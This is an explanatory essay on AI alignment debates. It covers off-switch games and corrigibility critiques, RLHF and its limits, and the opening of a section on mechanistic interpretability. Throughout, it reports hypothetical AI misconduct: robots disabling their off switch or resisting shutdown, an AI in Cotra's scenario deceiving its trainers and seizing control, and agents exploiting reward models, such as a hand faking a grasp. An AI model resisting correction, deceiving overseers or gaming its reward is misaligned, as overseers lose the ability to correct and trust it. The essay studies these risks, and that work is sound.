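| +5 (0.495), +10 (0.495), −1,000 (0.01) | 10% | −2.58 | 0 | 5.68 |

In the second row the robot bypasses the human, although the true U may be −1,000. If she sees the danger and reaches for the switch, the robot can only treat that as an error, because it assigns zero probability to every negative value and no evidence can raise it. Even if the robot knew that she never erred, acting and waiting would tie at 7.5, so it would have no reason to prefer waiting.

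The third row shows that waiting becomes by far the best choice again if the designers assign just 1% probability to disaster. Much of the argument between Berkeley and MIRI is about whether designers can rely on having given the truth some probability.

### A critique older than the proposal

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to the field. A corrigible machine, as the paper defines it, tolerates or helps people's attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive its programmers, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it builds new systems only if those are corrigible too. The paper deals mainly with machines that have fixed goals and a shutdown button. Designers can reward such a machine for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right size of reward is hard to set. If the machine expects a reward of 10 from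 carrying on and 4 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects 15 from shutting down instead, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

*Corrigibility* also briefly dismisses the idea of a machine that is uncertain about its goals. In its example, which it calls overly simplistic, programmers tell a machine to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

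The drugging example can't be a critique of assistance games, because it was published before them. MIRI announced the paper it comes from in *New paper* (2014) that October, about twenty months before CIRL. The machine in the example is also cruder than the robot in an assistance game, which would treat a person's dash for the switch as evidence about what she wants. So anyone who quotes the example against Russell's proposal is attacking something else.

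The reasoning behind the example does carry over. The drugging machine can change its estimate of which drug is best, but it can't revise the rule that satisfaction is what counts. Likewise, the robot with the wrong prior can shift probability between +5 and +10 but not to any other value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have answered this where they discuss the earlier paper. They describe its results on making a machine indifferent to its off switch, and they present the robot's knowledge that it may be wrong as the key difference in their own approach. They do not mention that Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty and thought it inadequate.

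### Carey's sign error

Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI supported, did aim at the current proposal. His *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a game in which the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses the formula 2 + 52θ instead. To that robot the risky action looks worth 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games the sign error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2 to her, so her average is negative whatever she does.

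A shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would be a mistake. Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey. The human can now ask for the safe action and then give the shutdown instruction. This strategy earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can give the instruction, it does, and the losses return.

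Carey acknowledged that the earlier theorems hold if the robot's prior and reward formula contain no errors. He objected that people need a shutdown button precisely when something has gone wrong that nobody foresaw. Making the robot uncertain about sign errors as well would not be enough, he argued, because designers would then have to make it uncertain about everything that could matter. That would take an intractable amount of computation, so in practice they would rely on approximations with errors of their own. He also examined a proposal by other researchers, in which the robot obeys for a while, checks how well it predicts the human's instructions, and defers permanently if it predicts them badly. This fails if the robot's model of the world treats two different actions as one. The robot then predicts the instructions perfectly, passes the check, and keeps performing the wrong one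 of the two actions.

Carey's critique meets the standard for a fair one. He worked from the right text, said where its theorems apply, and thought it "quite feasible" to describe a system within the CIRL framework that keeps a small, separately verified shutdown module. His critique undercuts Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' broader conclusion that a CIRL formulation "naturally leads to corrigible incentives", but it doesn't refute a theorem, and they had left faulty models to future work.

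### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and a co-author of *Corrigibility*, raised an objection that doesn't assume a programming error. He called it the problem of fully updated deference because it concerns what an AI does once it has learned all it can.

If the human in the first row of the table errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. Suppose the robot can also disable the switch, study the human until it knows U, and then act only if U is positive. That is worth 6 minus any payoff lost to the study. If the loss is less than 1.4, the robot does better by disabling the switch. More generally, a robot defers because the human knows something that it doesn't, and it can often find that out without leaving her in control. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now.

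Yudkowsky considered whether designers could stop the AI from learning so much and found that this would be self-defeating. The AI has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour depends on what they want, and in that case it can learn what they want by watching them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged this gap in their conclusion. They described it as an important limitation of their model that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, they wrote, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Yudkowsky was therefore pressing a point that they had conceded in print, so his critique was not a strawman of the 2016 result. But the concession does not settle how much the limitation matters. A robot that learns U correctly and then acts only when U is positive does what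 a perfectly rational human would have allowed anyway, so losing the switch harms people only if the robot finishes learning and is still wrong.

### The exchange of October 2022

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to get the two sides to talk. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he explained Yudkowsky's argument to a general audience and then published what Russell and Yudkowsky wrote about it. He illustrated the argument with an AI whose makers tried to aim it at human preferences and mostly failed, so it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The makers tell it that they know the colour better than it does, so by its own goals it should let them shut it down. It asks them what the colour is, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

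Alexander also reported the more practical doubt that nobody knows how to build uncertainty about human preferences into a system that learns by small adjustments to its weights. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that AlphaZero, which plays board games, works partly by old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky granted that developers can train such programs to pursue precise goals in artificial environments they fully understand, but denied that they can make one pursue actual paperclips in the outside world rather than a webcam image that looks right.

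Russell also thought that Alexander undersold the idea of giving a machine a method for learning preferences. Alexander had said that this only moves the problem up a level, because programmers still have to get the method right. Russell replied that, by this argument, writing a provably correct algorithm for square roots achieves nothing, and neither does the rest of computer science. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human preferences. He accepted that finding one would be progress towards what he calls a Sovereign, an AI that acts on human values so well that nobody needs to stop it. But he thought it would be no progress towards an AI that people can stop, because an AI with the wrong method would learn the wrong thing from people, act on it, and resist their attempts to correct the method.

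On the off switch, Russell returned to the 2016 result. An AI of the kind he proposes starts with a weak prior over many possibilities and narrows it gradually. While it is uncertain, it acts cautiously and asks permission. He saw no problem if the AI chooses only to keep observing and this is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing might do harm, for instance because the AI is blocking a railway line, the human's permission matters again and the AI asks for it. He said that the MIRI argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal", because it ends with an AI that is completely certain of something terrible. He wrote that this could happen only if the designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero.

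Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking well before it is certain, once it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain. He feared that for any learning rule anybody currently knows how to state, the AI's average estimate at that point would be so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. Alexander declined to judge between them, but thought Yudkowsky was right if the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, and Russell was right otherwise.

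### Was it a misunderstanding?

Russell's complaint applies better to the paperclip story than to the argument. The story depends on an AI that has ruled out nearly everything people care about, and Alexander said he chose a deliberately outrageous example. But an uncorrectable error can also arise without a prior of zero, if the robot has a wrong model of how behaviour reflects wishes.

Suppose a robot gives equal probability to a man wanting to smoke and wanting to quit, and its designers assumed that people do what they want 90% of the time. The man wants to quit, but he is addicted and smokes on seven of the next ten days. Each day he smokes multiplies the robot's odds that he wants to smoke by nine, and each day he abstains divides them by nine. After ten days, the robot's odds that he wants to smoke are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The robot reaches this wrong conclusion even though it initially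 gave the truth a probability of one half, and it will grow more confident in its mistake if he keeps smoking on most days.

Researchers on both sides knew about this difficulty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that a naive use of CIRL may infer the wrong reward, and cites a result that a robot can learn nothing about people's goals from their behaviour without some assumption about how they are irrational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which Russell co-wrote with Malik, Palaniappan and others, presents a much faster way to solve the game that does not assume the human is rational. The robot still needs some account of the human's errors, and that account may be wrong.

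Russell and Alexander also meant different things by a small error. Alexander wrote that the argument still works if the AI's goal is 0.1% different from the true one. Russell replied that such an AI would still do far better for people than they could do unaided. He had defined the difference by its result, so that people still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had when the AI pursues the slightly wrong goal. Yudkowsky worried about a slight mistake in the learning rule that leads to a terrible result. Russell's point is correct under his definition, but a programmer's small mistake may not be small in that sense.

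Neither man proved his side of the crux. Russell said that absolute certainty about something false "should never happen", which is good advice to a designer but doesn't show that designers will manage it. He proposed no particular prior for Yudkowsky to attack. Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone stated a rule clearly in English, he could show how it would kill them, and that all other rules would be too vague to mean anything. Someone could test the first prediction by offering him a precise rule, but he could escape the test by calling the rule vague, so the test would need a formal proposal.

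### The view from inside Russell's centre

Lawrence Chan, then a doctoral student at CHAI with Russell as one of his advisers, responded to Alexander's post in a personal capacity. He thought it a mistake to treat the centre as a single agent pursuing assistance games. By his estimate, fewer than half of its people worked specifically on the safety of very advanced AI, and perhaps a quarter of those worked on CIRL. A critic who writes "CHAI believes" is therefore already on uncertain ground. (The researcher Alex Flint's summary of the centre's agenda also needed correcting.)

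Chan said that his own position was much closer to Yudkowsky's. He thought CIRL had a thin margin of error, because a mistake in the prior or in the model of the human can lead to very bad behaviour, which is exactly when people want to be able to shut the system down. He added that another student had informally surveyed the centre and found that two thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. The survey is unpublished, and Chan did not say how many students answered or what the question was, so it is weak evidence about the centre. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Yudkowsky's side had simply failed to understand the proposal, since these students had easy access to it. Chan also thought that the two men were talking past each other and that Russell's views were more nuanced than the exchange suggests. He said Russell had thought a lot about how to keep an AI corrigible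 throughout its operation.

Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's who has published on assistance games, called the formalism "math poetry about what we want". In his view, it describes how a good assistant would behave but leaves open how to build one. He separated the problem of what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from the problem of making it do that, for which deep learning is one approach. Deep learning gives developers a program that they did not design and can't easily make reason in an assistance-like way. He therefore did not work on assistance games, although he said he would be excited about them if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

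Shah's reading also changes what fully updated deference shows. He accepted that an assistive AI may refuse to be turned off, and did not consider this a fault in the ideal. Good parents don't act on an angry toddler's wish that they were dead. He thought a correctly specified AI would be very careful about when to stop learning, because it might have billions of years to use what it learned. It could well spend a thousand years learning one more useful fact about human preferences. He agreed that nobody knows how to specify the AI correctly, and that slight errors might be fatal. But he was less sure than Yudkowsky that they would be, because people give plenty of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and a realistic system would consider what they say as well as what they do. The man who smokes could tell the robot that he wants to quit, though its designers would have to decide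 how far it should believe him.

A defender could make strong claims for assistance games and retreat to "math poetry" when challenged. Shah doesn't seem to have done this, since he gave the formalism's limitation as his reason for working on other things. Russell and his co-authors, however, presented the off-switch result as advice to designers. Carey's objection is fair against a reader who takes that advice as a blueprint, but has little force against Shah, who had already said that the formalism does not tell anyone how to build such a system.

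Critics have misstated Shah's own view as well. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum described Russell's agenda as widely seen as "mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", and cited Shah's review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and comments by another researcher, Alex Turner. A reader followed both links and found no such claim in either. Shah then confirmed that his review did not support it. He wrote that he was mildly against working on assistance games but didn't consider them irrelevant, and that he had helped apply deep learning to them. Turner, when asked, said with moderate confidence that he did think them mostly irrelevant, so the post was right about his view, although the comments it linked to did not show this.

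### The proposal since 2024

Russell's own group has since narrowed the off-switch result. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the authors, dropped this assumption and found that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has some code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

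| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for permission, her best choice is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. This averages 1 over all four cases. The pair do better if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that a question means new code, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So the best possible assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though its probabilities are correct and its user makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the robot defers less often when its designers give the human more information or let the robot send her more messages.

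Critics who still attribute to Russell the view that an uncertain robot will always defer to a rational human are attacking a superseded version. But the newer model does not resolve Carey's or Yudkowsky's critique, because its players still know the true structure of the game, including the right prior. Garber and colleagues list Carey's paper among the works that relaxed assumptions of the original game, which suggests that the proponents came to see his critique as part of the same research. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human who reasons imperfectly and found that an AI must be uncertain about her preferences to leave its off switch alone. They call this uncertainty a necessary condition, which is weaker than the hope that it would be enough.

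In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each step between acting on its own and asking for oversight. The 2016 game is a special case with a single step. The AI asks because of the rewards it has learned, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about the human's rewards. The problem of fully updated deference arises when the AI's uncertainty runs out, so in its original form it doesn't apply to this model. A critic would instead have to ask whether the AI has learned the right rewards.

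*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-authored, used an assistance game to train an AI to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft without being told which house they had in mind. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because almost any block placed without knowing the goal is wrong, so the assistant soon learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success when they trained a neural network to predict the rewards and the human's next actions, and combined it with the kind of search that AlphaZero uses. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158 and placed 27% of the house itself. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the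 assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

This result weakens the claim that nobody can combine assistance games with deep learning, and it supports what Russell said in 2022 about search. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's reply, which was about goals in a world that the programmers don't fully understand. Laidlaw and colleagues knew every rule of their small world and scored each block against the true plan of the house. They also drew the training and test houses from the same collection, so the assistant's expectations about what people might want were roughly right from the start. The experiment had no off switch, and they didn't claim to have solved shutdown, so the corrigibility critiques don't count against what they found.

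Advocates of assistance games have the larger ambition of using them instead of RLHF to train language models. In that setting, developers would have no collection of correct plans to learn from. They would need a model of everything a user might want and of how people's words relate to their wishes, and Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections would apply to any errors in that model.

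## Was RLHF ever proposed as a way to align AI systems smarter than people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which advocates of assistance games hope to replace, started out close to an assistance game itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, remarked that their method could count as a special case of CIRL in which the human does nothing except state preferences. By 2023 it had become the main way to adapt chatbots before release. Critics object that it will fail on systems more capable than people, and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work at OpenAI, has answered that he expected simple versions of it to run into trouble there too. Both can be right, because people make three different claims about RLHF:

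- The component claim: RLHF helps to make AI systems do what people want, alongside other methods.
- The baseline claim: RLHF is the simple method that researchers should get working first, because better methods will build on it and have to beat it.
- The sufficiency claim: RLHF alone is enough to align systems more capable than the people who judge them.

A critic's argument that people can't judge the plans of a superhuman machine nearly refutes the sufficiency claim. Someone who holds the baseline claim accepts the argument and cites it as a reason to work on something better. The component claim doesn't concern superhuman machines.

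### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise success but can't easily score or demonstrate it. For example, it is hard to write a function that scores how well a robot has scrambled an egg. Their method has three parts that run at the same time.

1. People compare. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or declines to judge.
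2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives every moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up to a total R. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). If the totals are 3 and 2, the prediction is 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to raise the reward model's score. As the agent discovers new behaviour, people compare new clips and the reward model improves.

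(Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%.)

The method needs little human time because the reward model scores the behavior that people don't watch. With 700 comparisons, agents controlling simulated robots did nearly as well as agents that received the true score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. But the reward model only approximates a person's judgment, and an agent will exploit its mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to long rallies. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Developers train chatbots in much the same way, except that people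 compare two conversations instead of two clips.

### When the judge cannot tell

Anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip, but OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, already warned that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct.

The reward model learns what people approve of, and reinforcement learning then searches for whatever earns the most approval. If evaluators can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the search finds convincing ones. Evaluators have made such mistakes even with systems that weren't smarter than they were. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who saw only a flat picture of the scene. The hand learned to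 move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. The paper also cites a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, although they had unlimited time to check them.

More feedback fixed the Pong agent because the people watching could see that it never scored. It wouldn't fix the hand if they kept watching the same flat picture, because they would make the same mistake in each new comparison. With a system more capable than its evaluators, the same problem would arise on many tasks at once, and the system might work out for itself what they fail to notice.

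Comparisons also lose information when evaluators are honest and reasonably alert. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always scores type A actions 1. She recognises the value of type B actions 40% of the time and scores them 10, but overlooks it the other 60% and scores them 0. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model gets no information about how much higher B scored when it won.

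### What the proponents wrote, 2017 to 2022

The 2017 paper presented RLHF as one component of aligning AI. Christiano and colleagues called their result "a step towards practical applications" of reinforcement learning. They wrote that communicating people's actual objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing worries about machines whose objectives differ from people's values. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, about the same work, described a person's ability to spot and correct bad behaviour as "a crucial part of any safety system".

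*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to claiming that RLHF would be enough. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, and his colleagues wanted a method that would scale to agents with superhuman performance in many domains. They hoped that a good enough reward model would remove a whole family of problems, including agents that resist being switched off, cheat when nobody is watching, or cause needless side effects, and they called reward modelling a "one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems".

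Leike and colleagues supported this ambition with a short proof. They defined a reward that the agent gets only for staying within the set of possible histories in which it behaves well. If that set isn't empty, an agent that maximizes this reward behaves well. This shows that a suitable reward exists, but not how to learn it, as they acknowledged. They also listed five obstacles, from the amount of feedback required to agents that behave badly even when the reward is right. They thought the greatest weakness of their approach might be that the agent could exploit errors in the reward model.

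They also said that unaided people could not use reward modelling on tasks whose results they can't evaluate, such as machine code or changes to an ecosystem. They proposed training a series of agents, each of which would help people judge the next, more capable one. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, the user would rely on an earlier agent that summarises the plot and checks the grammar, which are easier tasks than writing a book. They called this recursive reward modelling and left open whether small errors would grow from one agent to the next.

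A critic could quote "one-stop solution" accurately and still strawman Leike and colleagues by dropping its context, as Walton and Macagno describe. In the same paper, they warn that the research direction "should not be understood as a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment". They proposed to find out whether an extended version of the baseline would scale.

By 2022 companies were selling models trained with RLHF. In January OpenAI made InstructGPT, a set of language models trained this way, the default for its paying developers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credits "techniques developed through our alignment research" and describes the models as better than GPT-3 at following users' intentions, more truthful and less toxic. These are component claims about products on sale. OpenAI's alignment plan of that August, reproduced in *OpenAI's alignment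 plans*, likewise calls RLHF "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today". *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* reports that "this alignment training" improved Anthropic's models on almost all the standard language tests its researchers tried.

None of these statements is a promise about machines smarter than people, but the companies used "alignment" both for making a chatbot follow instructions and for keeping a superhuman system under control. A reader who knew only the second meaning could easily take "aligning language models" to mean that OpenAI had begun to solve that problem, and OpenAI's announcement did little to prevent this misunderstanding.

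### Christiano's account of his reasons

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible strategy for alignment was to have people evaluate an AI system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to produce actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this strategy to run into difficulties and thought they might turn out to be "totally unworkable", because evaluating consequences is hard and a system might behave well until it is strong enough to turn on people too quickly for anyone to correct it.

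He already had improvements in mind, such as amplification. But before 2017, he wrote, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in its deeper flaws. He worked on RLHF to remove that objection and to prompt work on fixing the flaws. He also argued that people learn more about a failure by building the system that fails than by reasoning about it in advance.

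Christiano made this baseline claim after the event, and a proponent who has heard the objections may wrongly remember having always agreed with them. But the 2018 paper supports his account. When Leike and colleagues wrote that unaided people can't handle some tasks, they cited work by Christiano from that year, so he had published the limitation long before critics began to write about ChatGPT.

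Christiano also wrote that researchers should "reject a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'" and justify each project by arguing that it addresses an important failure. He was particularly keen on research into training models to answer correctly when human judges can't easily check the answers.

Christiano's one ambitious view was that solving the tractable problems with feedback, by combining human and AI judgement and by training against deliberately difficult cases, would give researchers "a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman AI". This is stronger than the baseline claim but weaker than the sufficiency claim, since it concerns an improved method and only modestly superhuman systems. Critics who disagree with Christiano would do best to dispute this claim. He thought the main weakness in their arguments was that nearly all of them apply only beyond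 human level, and nobody has shown how far beyond. He considered it an open empirical question whether a model will learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made deception plausible but couldn't raise its probability from 50% to 90%. He also thought critics had not shown that fundamental improvements to RLHF were infeasible. He conceded that most of the benefits he claimed would not be real if critics could show that the whole approach was impractical.

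### What the critics took the claim to be

Six months earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had published a detailed argument about where training on human feedback leads. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model named Alex on a wide range of hard tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Her argument goes in steps:

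1. Training makes Alex a capable planner that understands how the world works, including its own training and the psychology of the people who run it.
2. People make systematic errors when they judge Alex, so it sometimes earns more reward by deceiving them than by doing what they want.
3. Alex understands this, so it learns to look safe at all times and to manipulate people where that pays. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
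4. Once the company puts many copies of Alex to work on research, people understand less and less of what the copies do. Alex can then get what it wants by taking control from them, whether it wants reward or something else.

If people caught an early attempt at takeover and punished it, she argued, they would probably teach Alex to be more patient.

Cotra did not attribute the sufficiency claim to Christiano or Leike. She assumed that companies race ahead, that this kind of training is enough to produce extremely powerful models, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopted the first and third assumptions to work out what would happen without special efforts, and did not claim that they were true, although she did expect somebody to try to race ahead. In Walton and Macagno's terms, she supposed a position instead of attributing it to anyone. When someone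 asked in an online discussion of her essay why safety researchers had worked on human feedback, the answer was that many of them, including Christiano, agreed that human feedback alone would probably lead to a takeover, and wanted it as a foundation for better methods.

Early in 2023, a researcher posted a list of 20 problems with RLHF to a forum, including models that agree insincerely with their users, human evaluators who make predictable mistakes, and the cost of collecting enough feedback. He aimed the list at the plain method developers had used for ChatGPT, not at RLHF as one building block in a larger plan, and he conceded that the last few problems applied to every technique for language models. He also wrote that feedback is so confusing that even junior alignment researchers like himself had thought RLHF a fairly good solution to the problem of specifying the right objective.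 So at least one person in the field had come to believe something close to the claim that RLHF is sufficient, even though none of its leading proponents had asserted it.

Casper and colleagues published the most systematic critique of RLHF in 2023. They called a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They classified 13 of the 23 problems they describe as tractable and 10 as fundamental.

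| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | A tractable example | A fundamental example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Tired or hurried evaluators make mistakes | People cannot judge difficult tasks well |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Checking a reward model is difficult and expensive | One reward cannot represent a diverse society |
| Trained system | 4 | 2 | Hostile users can trick it | It can fail in new situations although every reward in training was correct |
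| Training the reward model and the system together | 2 | 0 | The system stops producing the outputs that would reveal an error | None |

Some of RLHF's fundamental problems would remain even if people could perfectly judge AI systems smarter than themselves. For example, evaluators agree with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time, and standard methods treat their disagreement as noise, so the majority's view prevails.

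Whether a problem with RLHF is "fundamental" depends on what counts as RLHF. If people judge a system with the help of another AI system, as Leike and colleagues proposed, one reader may call the result improved RLHF and another may call it a replacement. The first will consider the difficulty of judging hard tasks tractable and the second will consider it fundamental, though they may agree on every fact. Casper and colleagues admitted that their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems was soft. "RLHF" has no settled boundary, like the job candidate's "books" in Lewiński's example, so a proponent who says that RLHF can overcome the problem should state which version they mean.

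Their critique does not strawman anyone, because it is about how developers use RLHF. They noted that RLHF is both a technique for studying alignment and a method for aligning products, and wrote that they were assessing the second use. They concluded that relying heavily on RLHF is risky and that developers should combine several safety measures that fail in different ways. When they presented the survey to forum readers, they quoted Christiano's description of RLHF as a basic solution and complained that it had since advanced AI capabilities more than safety. They knew RLHF had been proposed as a baseline, and their complaint was that the industry had kept the baseline and neglected the improvements.

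### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

Some critics had a different objection, that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. If true, this would count against RLHF no matter how modestly its proponents described it. Christiano replied that RLHF hardly mattered to companies' revenue at the time and that others would have developed it once it did. He also thought it unwise to try to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want.

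The first commenter under his post found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he thought was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

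Commenters disagreed about how much RLHF had improved language models. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate outputs that people rated highly and a later one with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, and one regular user thought the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and the first of the two. But OpenAI might have changed other things too. Then Microsoft released a chatbot nicknamed Sydney, which behaved erratically. Commenters believed, based on another writer's guesses, that it had been trained without RLHF. The first commenter took its failure as a sign that RLHF made the difference between a viable and an unviable product. Someone replied that poor training by Microsoft was to blame instead. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might matter little for producing good answers but a lot for avoiding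 terrible ones, which companies care about.

Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing once they compared units. The commenter had been counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and the commenter estimated eight to sixteen. Both men offered these as guesses in early 2023. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

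He also conceded a point that mattered more for his theory of impact. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to the methods that build on it, but most of that follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3. He had expected techniques such as debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He wrote that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suit small models, and he found this the most compelling argument against his work's impact. Lakatos asked scientists to admit failed predictions in this way.

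### Who believed that feedback was enough?

None of the leading proponents wrote that plain RLHF would align systems smarter than people, and several wrote that it would not. Company announcements were consistent with the belief that it would, but didn't state it. The forum list shows that some newcomers believed something like it. Cotra wrote that many AI researchers and executives did not seem to expect a takeover in her scenario, but she added that their views might be unclear to her, so her remark can't be cited as evidence that they thought feedback was sufficient.

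A company can also act as if RLHF were sufficient without anyone claiming that it is. If it trained ever more capable models on human approval, took only basic precautions, and released them, it would be relying on RLHF being enough to keep its users safe. Cotra and Casper and colleagues are both most persuasive against this kind of reliance. To show that a particular company is relying on RLHF in this way, a critic needs evidence of how it trains and tests its models, and can't use Christiano's opinions instead.

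Alignment researchers now routinely state this limit. A research summary that the forum LessWrong lists with *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* treats RLHF as the standard way to adapt models after pre-training, but warns that RLHF might "train models to tell us what we want to hear even if it's wrong". It presents supervising superhuman models as a key unsolved problem.

The target of the critique has also changed, since developers do not rely on human feedback alone. When a program checks the answers and supplies the reward, as in mathematics and coding, the objection that people can't judge the answers is much weaker, though a system can still learn to exploit a flawed check. No such program exists for legal advice, business plans or the safety of a new AI system, so developers still depend on human judgement there.

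## What was mechanistic interpretability supposed to deliver, and did its defenders retreat?

RLHF gives little help when people can't tell a good output from a convincing one. Mechanistic interpretability offers another kind of evidence, since its researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Many of them hoped to catch systems that behave well only while people are watching. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind about the field, writes that it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years and generated "enormous hype". In December 2025 Nanda's team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, which critics had for years called unreachable. The team may have been following the evidence or retreating to a claim too modest to attack.

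### What researchers look for inside a network

When a chatbot processes a word, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These change with every input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can record and alter every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain, but the activations have no labels showing what they represent.

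A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something people recognise, such as French text. It would be convenient if each neuron (one position in the list) stood for one feature. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. They therefore look for features in combinations of neurons, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from f. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, the simplest version trains the SAE to minimise

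sum of (x − x̂)² + λ × sum of f

The squared differences penalise a poor copy, the sum of f penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature strongly and try to name it.

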